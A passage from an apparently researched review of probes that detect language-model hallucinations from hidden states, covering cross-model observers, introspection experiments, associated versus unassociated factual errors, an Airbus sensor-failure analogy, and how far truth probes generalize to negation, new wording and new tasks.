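Obeso and colleagues, who detected invented names and dates in long answers, trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers. They then ran each model on the other four models' answers and used its probe to score them. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a probe on its own model's text, and the researchers conclude that the probes mostly capture signs of error common to all the models.

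The larger observers did better on every generator's text. This suggests a large observer can outperform a small generator's own probe, although larger models also get more LoRA weights, which may explain part of their advantage. Text from larger generators was harder to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's text may include correct details that a smaller observer never learned, so the observer can't distinguish them from fabricated ones.

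The source of the training answers made little difference either. A probe on Mistral Small 24B scored about the same, within 0.02, whether it was trained on that model's answers or on Llama 3.1 8B's.

Han and colleagues ran a similar test on single claims from biographies, using Llama models of different sizes. The table gives AUROCs with a margin of error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02.

| Generator | Generator's own probe | 3B observer | 8B observer | 70B observer |
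|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On claims from the largest Llama model, observers with 8 and 70 billion parameters did as well as the generator's own probe. The 3-billion-parameter observer did worse, which fits the idea that an observer needs enough knowledge of its own. But all these observers are from the generator's family, and models in a family tend to share training data. On claims from GPT-4o-mini, a model from another developer, even the 405-billion-parameter observer reached only 0.71.

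Han and colleagues' method may also hide an advantage that the generator has. Their probes score each claim as a separate sentence, so even the generator's own probe never uses the hidden states behind the original answer. Obeso and colleagues' test doesn't have this weakness because it uses the original text.

When an observer performs as well as the generator's own probe, the comparison gives no evidence that the generator's probe is more than a second reader, as the observer is. A second reader can still be useful. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues averaged their probe's score with the score of a separate program trained to mark unsupported words. The combination reached 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the probe alone and 0.864 for the other program, so the two must have made partly different errors.

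When claims come from memory, the observer's errors may overlap more with the generator's. Models learn from much of the same public text, so an observer may have learned the same misconception as the generator and give the false claim a reassuring score. A reassuring score from an observer is therefore weaker evidence than a check against an independent source, and the AUROC doesn't measure how much weaker.

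### What would show privileged information

Information in a model's hidden states is privileged if an outsider can't get it from the text. A fair test would use the same claims, labels and type of probe, and change only the model that supplies the hidden states. The generator's states would have to predict its errors better than other models' states do, including those of stronger models. This advantage would also have to come from something specific to the generator, not from a better representation of text in general.

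Equal AUROCs don't rule out privileged information, because two probes can reach the same score by catching different errors. A more sensitive test would measure whether a probe scores higher with both models' hidden states than with the observer's alone.

A probe on the generator could be worth having even if an observer matched its accuracy, because it needs less computation. The generator has already computed its hidden states, so only the probe remains to be run. An observer must first process the response, which took Rathmayr and colleagues' observers between 60 and 198 milliseconds, while the probe itself took less than half a millisecond. Song, Lederman and colleagues use a similar standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, where they say that a model introspects only if it obtains information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could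 with the same amount of computation or less.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for example, the researchers trained one probe on Llama's hidden states at the end of the question and others on the hidden states of different models reading the same question. They trained all the probes with labels showing whether Llama had answered correctly.

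On the full sets of questions, a model's own states did not reliably predict its results better than other models' states did. Gemma's states predicted Gemma's results slightly better, by about 0.02. But they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' results, so Gemma probably just represents questions better.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that one model could answer a question also predicted that the other would answer it correctly. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this overlap was hiding a difference between reading a model's own internal states and reading another model's. They therefore compared the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

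Here a model's own states had a small advantage on factual questions. In a version of the test that added a model with 32 billion parameters, each model's own states beat the best outside states by between 0.015 and 0.034 on two of the three factual sets. The advantage was less consistent on the third set and not reliable in mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit the recall of particular facts. Models retain different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is largely visible in the problem itself.

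This is the best evidence of privileged information, but the effect is very weak. Judging from the published figures, the models' own probes scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the selected trivia questions, close to guessing. The selection also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's states indicate that Gemma knows an answer, a probe reading them tends to predict that Llama is right too, which is a mistake on questions where Gemma was right and Llama wrong. The gap is therefore evidence that some information is model-specific, but not that the benefit would be this large in ordinary use, since the full sets showed almost none.

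The probes in this test also made their predictions of success before the model had answered. Orgad and colleagues found a stronger signal in the tokens that state the exact answer. Making the comparison at those tokens, on questions where models disagree, would be more informative about false claims.

Any such comparison also needs a control that uses only the visible text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the hidden states. Combining the two did no better than the features alone. The models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were easy to see in the text.

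In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues removed this source of clues by asking models whether a given conclusion followed from its premises. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of this information had already reached the model's output scores, since the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.89. Another small model, given the same arguments, classified about 92% of them correctly. A probe can therefore detect information that is missing from a model's answers even when another model could supply the same information.

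### When a model reports on its own states

A model might also report on its internal states in words, without a probe. P(True), which asks a model to judge its own answer, is one simple attempt, but the model's verdict can miss information that its hidden states contain. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported, the AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, while probes on the same models reached 0.88 to 0.89. They tried only one wording of the question, so a better one might narrow the gap.

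The main experiments on introspection use concept injection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the internal representation of a known concept to a model's hidden states and checked whether the model reported it. Some models sometimes detected the change and named the concept, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally doing best. But Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and detecting an injected concept is a different task from detecting that a remembered fact is wrong. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models couldn't reliably distinguish changes to their hidden states from changes to their input, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual. In a second kind of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and classifiers that used only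 the input did equally well.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a December review of a year of concept-injection research, repeated the experiments on many models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. It calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other explanations account for much of the apparent success and generally weaken the case for introspection, without ruling it out. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine in this way, and Shiller argues that researchers with that access now have to show that their models are different.

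## Why some false claims look like knowledge from the inside

A language model might complete the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but he built his career in Chicago, so the two names often appear together in training text. Given the same sentence about Brenda Johnston, a person it has learned nothing about, the model might write "Portland". Both answers may be wrong, but the model probably reached them in different ways. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference largely determines whether a detector can catch the error.

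They call the Chicago answer an associated hallucination, because it comes from a strong learned link to the subject, and the Portland answer an unassociated hallucination, because no such link exists. In their view, hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, true or not. A detector that reads those states would then classify an associated error as knowledge. Such links can mislead people too. The paper gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as an example of a true sentence, but he taught law there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

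### How a model recalls a fact

Cheang and colleagues start from a three-step account of factual recall that Geva and colleagues published in 2023. In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject to the hidden states at the subject's tokens, so the one at "Obama" comes to encode facts about him and places linked to him. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt, here "of", where the model predicts the next word. The upper layers then extract the attribute that fits the question, and "Honolulu" becomes the most probable continuation.

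None of these steps checks whether the attribute is true. If training has tied Obama more closely to Chicago than to Honolulu, the upper layers can extract "Chicago" the same way they would extract "Honolulu". For Brenda Johnston, the early layers add little information and little reaches the last token, so the model predicts one of the cities that often follow "was born in the city of".

### Sorting errors by hiding the subject

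The Obama and Johnston examples are only illustrations. For their experiments, Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates from Wikidata, a public database. They avoided birthplaces and similar facts because a city, a state and a country can all be acceptable answers. Two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, answered every question, always choosing the most probable next token.

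To sort the wrong answers, the team ran each prompt again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, so that later tokens couldn't draw on the person's name. They then measured how much the output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is the one after blocking and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

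where each sum runs over all the options. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 if the two distributions have no option in common. Suppose that "Chicago" has a probability of 80% with the name visible and 20% without it. Treating all other cities as a single option, the divergence is about 0.19. If "Portland" falls only from 30% to 25%, it is about 0.002.

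Wrong answers counted as associated if their divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. For LLaMA-3-8B, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, and the numbers for Mistral were similar. The cut-off is strict, because an associated error had to depend on the name more than the average correct answer did. Some errors labelled unassociated may still involve a fair amount of recall.

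### What the detectors missed

The team trained detectors to separate 1,000 correct answers from 1,000 errors of one type and tested them on 200 new examples of each. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
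| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal worked well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. With Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. With LLaMA, measuring the agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.84 and 0.62, respectively. The lower score is what one would expect if associated errors tend to recur across samples.

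An AUROC of 0.69 is better than guessing but not very useful. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of the associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the correct answers. Even the 0.69 may not come from detecting truth. If associated errors were more common in questions about spouses than in questions about birth dates, for example, a probe could raise its AUROC just by recognizing the type of question.

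The arrangement of the hidden states helps explain the gap. Cheang and colleagues measured how similar in direction the last-token states were within each group, where 1 means identical. All three groups started at about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. In the first two groups, information about each person makes the hidden states differ. In unassociated errors, little of that information reaches the last token, so its state depends mostly on the prompt's shared wording. These states therefore stay similar to one another, which makes them easy for a linear probe to separate from the rest.

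The same pattern limited attempts to train LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. The team trained one copy to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. This copy refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. A second copy, trained to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, still refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

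Popularity matters because models see more text about famous people. Using monthly views of Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of fame, Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three bands:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Answers about famous people were much more often right, but 29% of the mistakes about them were associated errors, compared with about 1% in the lowest band. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a larger share of the errors they see will be ones that detectors miss.

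### How much of this the labels build in

Part of the result follows from the labeling. Cheang and colleagues used blocked attention to decide which errors were associated, so blocking attention was bound to change those answers strongly. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, which they regard as independent support. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject or at the last token also affected associated errors in much the same way as correct answers, and had weaker effects on unassociated errors.

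The reply is only partly convincing. The subject's tokens can influence the last token only through attention, so corrupting the hidden states at the subject can affect the last token only through the same pathway that the team used to assign the labels. The popularity figures are better evidence because they come from Wikipedia and don't depend on the intervention.

The labels ensure that associated errors depend on the subject, but these errors could still differ from correct answers in other ways. A probe trained on 1,000 examples of each could have detected such a difference, but it detected very little. The detectors' high scores for unassociated errors are less surprising than their failure on associated ones, since the labelling put the errors least like recall into the unassociated group.

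The experiments tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short answers about four kinds of fact. They don't show how often associated errors occur in long answers or in larger models.

### When a familiar name prevents a refusal

Models also have internal signals for whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found these signals with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. In Gemma 2 models, some directions were active when the model could recall facts about a film, city, song or athlete, and others were active when it could not.

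Strengthening an "unknown" direction made the chat model decline questions about known entities, while strengthening a "known" direction made it invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The "unknown" directions also disrupted the attention that normally carries an entity's attributes to the last token, which fits the weak flow of information behind unassociated errors.

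*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

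This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Probably, the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable title, so the model gave a plausible one. The evidence comes from a few detailed cases, and the researchers say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

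A signal for familiar names can keep a model from inventing many facts about obscure people, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular claim about a famous person is true. Refusals can therefore reduce the number of errors but leave ones that are harder to detect on average. In Cheang and colleagues' LLaMA data, 16% of the errors were associated. If the model refused 82% of the unassociated errors and 28% of the associated ones, as in the refusal experiment, about 1,330 unassociated and 1,010 associated errors would remain, raising the associated share to 43%.

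### Evidence from the question and from the answer

If hidden states mostly reflect recall, it is less clear what a probe detects when a model has little to recall. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* suggests that in that case probes rely on the answer itself. The researchers trained probes on models' answers to four sets of factual questions. They then blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's output changed.

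They called a case question-anchored if the verdict changed and answer-anchored if it didn't. In another test, they ran the answer through the model without the question. The probe's scores changed substantially for question-anchored cases but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. A probe can evidently get some evidence about truth from the answer alone.

Question-anchored answers were correct more often than answer-anchored ones and tended to concern more popular subjects. The researchers conclude that the signal comes through the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and from the answer when it doesn't. But the way they sorted the cases could contribute to this pattern. If blocking the question mostly turned verdicts of "true" into "false", the question-anchored group would consist largely of answers that the probe had first judged true, which would be correct more often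 anyway.

The distinction did help detection. One method predicted the type of each case and adjusted the attention between answer and question accordingly. With Llama-3-8B, it raised the AUROC from an ordinary probe's 0.78 to 0.83 on trivia, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on questions from web searches.

This doesn't contradict Cheang and colleagues' results, because the study didn't separate associated errors from unassociated ones. The question-anchored signal depends on information flowing from the subject to the answer, and that flow is strong in associated errors. So the signal may be least reliable for false claims about well-known subjects, although the study didn't test this.

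### Wrong answers when the model has the facts

A related error can occur even when a model has learned the correct fact. For example, a model might be asked which physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate the theory of special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may choose Einstein because his name is so strongly linked to relativity, although it could easily answer correctly if asked who formulated the theory.

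Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists except for one decisive fact, which rules one of them out. The researchers also asked the models two separate check questions, one about the decisive fact for each scientist. They tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek without web search, each at two levels of reasoning.

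| Model and mode | Wrong answers | Share of errors with both check questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 55% |

Across the eight combinations of model and mode, the model had answered both check questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where it made an error. It had answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of them. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight combinations.

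Having both facts still made a large difference. GPT-5.2 in its high mode was wrong on 6% of the questions for which it had both facts and 37% of the others. Gemini's 80% is less striking than it looks, because Gemini made only 92 errors and answered both check questions correctly for almost every pair.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the mistakes come from a misleading link between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. Fame alone doesn't explain them, because the models were less likely to choose the wrong scientist when that scientist was the more famous of the two. Models can also make mistakes when no special knowledge is needed. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

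Standard detectors had trouble with these errors. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions for which it had both facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 and three detectors based on hidden states scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

In a follow-up, *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the words that trigger such mistakes. One description mentioned a musician on the Warner Bros. Records label who did not belong to the All-Stars. The correct answer was Rod Stewart, but the model chose Eric Clapton, who had been in the All-Stars. Both men recorded for Warner Bros., but the model may have linked the label more strongly to Clapton.

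To test whether frequency in training can create such a bias, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three models on facts about them. Some facts were true of both people in a pair, and the researchers varied how often the training text linked a shared fact to one of them. The more often it did, the more that fact later biased the models towards that person, even though it was equally true of the other. The effect was large in one model and slight in another. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled the training text.

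Their detector removes the word or phrase that most affects the model's choice and measures how the preference changes. Without "Warner Bros. Records", the remaining evidence may lead the model to choose Stewart. If the original answer was right, removing the decisive phrase tends to leave the model undecided. A classifier trained on these changes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the questions for which Llama had both facts, and 0.79 on the full set. Hacking counted disturbing a system and observing its response among the grounds for believing an observation.

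The method needs many runs of the model and a second candidate answer to compare with the first. The scientist questions supply that candidate, and for some open-ended questions, the team had another language model propose one.

Tong and colleagues' explanation of why their detector works is also incomplete. They divide errors into four classes: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by part of the prompt, and unstable reasoning. Removing words should mainly help detect errors caused by distraction. Yet the detector's best result, 0.95, came on trivia questions, where they attributed only 11% of the errors to distraction and 48% to wrong knowledge. The classifier must be using something else as well on those questions.

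Wrong knowledge is the hardest kind of error to detect from a model's internal states, because the model gives the wrong answer even when nothing distracts it. Tong and colleagues consider comparison with outside evidence the most direct way to detect such errors.

### Two frozen sensors

Aircraft engineers have faced a similar problem. An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the side of an aircraft that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The wings stall above a certain angle, so the computers of an Airbus A320 use three of these sensors to keep the aircraft below that angle. If one sensor disagrees with the other two, the computers reject its reading.

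On 27 November 2008, an A320 on a check flight crashed into the sea off Perpignan, killing all seven people aboard. According to Albright (2016), a pilot who quotes the French investigators' findings, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering its three vane sensors, and water got into two of them. The water froze during the flight, and the two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal values for cruising. Because these readings agreed, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one that was right. The monitoring system didn't warn the crew of the blockage.

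Later in the flight, the crew slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to check that the automatic stall protection would activate, but it never did. A separate stall warning sounded at 99 knots, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation it came from the third sensor. The crew lost control while trying to recover. They had improvised the check, for which Airbus's manual specified about 14,000 feet, so the frozen sensors were not the only cause.

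Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* describes a similar failure on another Airbus in 2014. Two sensors gave matching false values, and the computer discarded the correct third value and pushed the nose down. The U.S. Department of Transportation now requires A320-family aircraft to have software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

In both sensors and language models, a check based on agreement can't detect an error that all the readings or answers share, and it may reject a correct one for being different. If a model names Chicago as Obama's birthplace in nine samples and Honolulu in one, a majority vote discards the right answer. Henry and Duta's proposal to give less weight to a sensor that differs from the majority has the same weakness.

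The parallel is loose in other respects. The vanes were separate devices that happened to freeze at similar angles, whereas a model's samples all come from the same weights, so shared errors are expected. A frozen vane is also broken, and a monitor could detect that it has stopped moving. When a model answers "Chicago", every step of recall may be working as it does for a true answer. The aircraft also still had one correct reading, while a model that has learned a false fact may not contain the correct one.

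The A320 did have one check that revealed the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew didn't notice it. This comparison worked because the second calculation didn't depend on the vanes. Hu and colleagues did something similar by giving a fact-checking program the full profiles of both scientists. On the questions for which Llama had both facts, the program scored 0.93, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy.

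## How far probes carry over to new subjects and other kinds of falsehood

Most of the probe results so far come from tests that resembled the training data. In use, a probe would be applied to subjects, phrasings and kinds of error that were absent from its labelled training data. Its accuracy depends on what has changed. The topic may be new while the sentences keep the same form, or a familiar fact may appear in unfamiliar words. The task may change, for example from trivia to summaries. The model may also make a different kind of error, such as changing a correct answer to agree with a user.

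### New topics

A new topic reduces accuracy less than the other changes do. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 71% accuracy on topics it hadn't been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the test with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got 69% to 88% on unseen topics, leaving out a set about capitals that overlapped heavily with one about cities. These figures slightly overstate typical accuracy because the researchers trained ten probes for each test and reported the best.

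Some models may not represent truth in the same way across topics. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, measured how far apart a model's internal states for true and false statements were at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. The separation peaked at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in the older Llama-2-7B only one topic, translations between Spanish and English, had a clear peak.

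### Negation and other logical forms

Levinstein and Herrmann also negated sentences about the same facts, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The ranges below cover three layers.

| Topic of the test statements | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on some negations |
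|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probes often got the answer backwards. Accuracy in the last column is also poor, even though those probes had trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on negated statements about the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. That feature may be whether the things named in a sentence belong together, which doesn't change when "doesn't" is added.

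Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a more specific explanation. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. The general direction, G, works the same way for all statements. The polarity direction, P, reverses when a statement is negated. In simplified form, with a plus for true statements and a minus for false ones:

affirmative statement: hidden state = average ± (G + P)

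negated statement: hidden state = average ± (G − P)

Suppose G is (1, 0), P is (0, 1.2), and the average is zero. True affirmative statements are then at (1, 1.2) and false ones at (−1, −1.2), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them has the direction (2, 2.4). A true negated statement is at (1, −1.2) and scores 2 × 1 − 2.4 × 1.2 = −0.88. This score is below the threshold of zero, so the probe flags the statement as false. A false negated statement scores 0.88, so the probe doesn't flag it.

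Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem in this example. True statements now average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so P cancels out and the probe classifies all four groups correctly.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that learns the two directions separately from simple statements. *Truth is Universal* reports that the classifier was 94% accurate on such statements. In more realistic scenarios where Llama 3 8B wrote the lies itself, the classifier was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. But G could be a mixture of narrower features, some of which might reverse under another change, such as a switch to French. When a reader raised this possibility, Bürger agreed that the tests couldn't rule it out.

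Bao and colleagues argue that whether a probe carries over depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers conclude that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction.

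The formulas above suggest how this could happen. A probe trained on affirmative statements gives a true negated statement a score of |G|² − |P|², where the bars denote length. The probe therefore works on negations whenever G is longer than P, and G may be longer relative to P in more capable models. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while doing barely better than chance.

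The researchers also tested whether probes could produce an apparent truth direction on their own. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the separation between true and false statements must come from what the model learned.

In the same model, probes trained on single statements also did better than chance on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse with "or" on three topics. Bao and colleagues report that probes transfer well from plain statements to multiple-choice and trivia questions. This is encouraging, but those questions still mainly test factual knowledge.

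### Unfamiliar wording

Wording can also change without affecting a statement's truth. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the film character Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−length-normalized log-probability)

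A text's perplexity is about 1.1 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a low score can't be due to a mismatch between training and test text. It suggests that truth has become harder to read from the hidden states. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but the scores fell as perplexity rose. P(True) fell too. In a separate test on exam questions, the decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

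Larger size did not prevent the decline. Of the models compared, the one with 70 billion parameters declined most and a Gemma model with 4 billion declined least. This complicates Bao and colleagues' finding that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models, since a direction that still works on negated statements may work less well when the text contains typos.

Some of the decline may instead occur because typos remove the fact as well as changing the wording, since a badly misspelled name may no longer identify anyone. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unlikely in ordinary use. Translation doesn't fit the pattern, because it reduced the AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity. Errors by the translation program might be partly responsible for the drop.

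Negation did not reduce the probes' accuracy when they were trained on negated statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least, the internal states still contained information about whether a negated statement was true, so a probe that fails on negations has learned the wrong direction.

Detecting false statements is harder when the wording changes and the probe is not retrained. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which changing only the style reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. The position of a false statement also matters. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

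### New tasks

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one task could detect errors in another. Their ten datasets covered tasks including trivia, mathematics, and judging whether film reviews were positive. Probes transferred mainly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that needed different skills, they did no better than token scores, which need no labelled examples. The researchers conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

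Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that earlier probes had failed because their training data were too narrow. A hyperplane is the boundary at which a linear probe's score equals its threshold, and a universal one would separate true from false in every task. To look for one, they collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained probes on 41 of them and tested the probes on the other eight, which covered short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion.

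The table gives average accuracy on those eight datasets for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69% | 70% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the same kind of task | 71% | 70% |
| The same, plus examples from the test dataset itself | 79% | 72% |

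The logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82% on that dataset but 54% on other data, so a good score on one dataset can be a poor guide to performance on others. Training on varied tasks recovered much of the loss. The variety mattered more than the number of examples, as ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

The second row is the fairest test of a universal boundary, because the probes were tested on a kind of task they hadn't been trained on. Their accuracy of 70% is better than the 65% from asking the model whether an answer was correct, but three verdicts in ten are still wrong. With Mistral-7B, the better probe reached 77%, compared with 64% for the best method without a probe.

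Even these results may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many datasets, so a probe could succeed partly by recognizing GPT-4's style, which would carry over between tasks. A similar cue might also explain why logistic regression rose from 64% to 90% on one set of news summaries once the training data included examples from that set. Style can't explain all the results, because the false answers to multiple-choice questions came from the questions' own options, and the probes beat chance on those too.

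Liu and colleagues take their results as evidence for a universal boundary between true and false statements, while Orgad and colleagues reject the idea. Their measurements are more consistent than these conclusions suggest. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task transfers poorly to tasks that need other skills, and Liu and colleagues found the same for TruthfulQA. Probes trained on many tasks transfer partly to new ones, but they are much less accurate there than on the tasks they were trained on.

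Changing the probe's design may also help it carry over to new subjects. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that reads the hidden states from every layer and learns how much weight to give each. They report significant gains over single-layer probes on material outside the training domain.

### A shortcut in a popular test

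Good results on a mixture of tasks can be misleading even within a single dataset. RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked the unsupported passages, covers answering questions from documents, writing summaries, and turning structured data into prose. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that errors were far more common in the structured-data task than in the other two.

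Among the test responses from Llama 2 7B, about 82% of the prose descriptions contained something unsupported, compared with roughly 34% of the answers and summaries. The team therefore tried a rule that flags every description and nothing else. It catches 54% of the faulty responses and wrongly flags 12% of the sound ones. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUROC is easy to calculate:

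AUROC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71

This rule doesn't use the response, yet it scored nearly as high as ReDeEP, a leading detector based on internal signals (0.73 to 0.75), and slightly higher than Azaria and Mitchell's classifier (0.70).

When the team scored each task separately, the main version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions, all below its overall score of 0.73. The overall score can be higher because it also compares responses from different tasks, and a detector can get many of those comparisons right just by giving descriptions higher scores.

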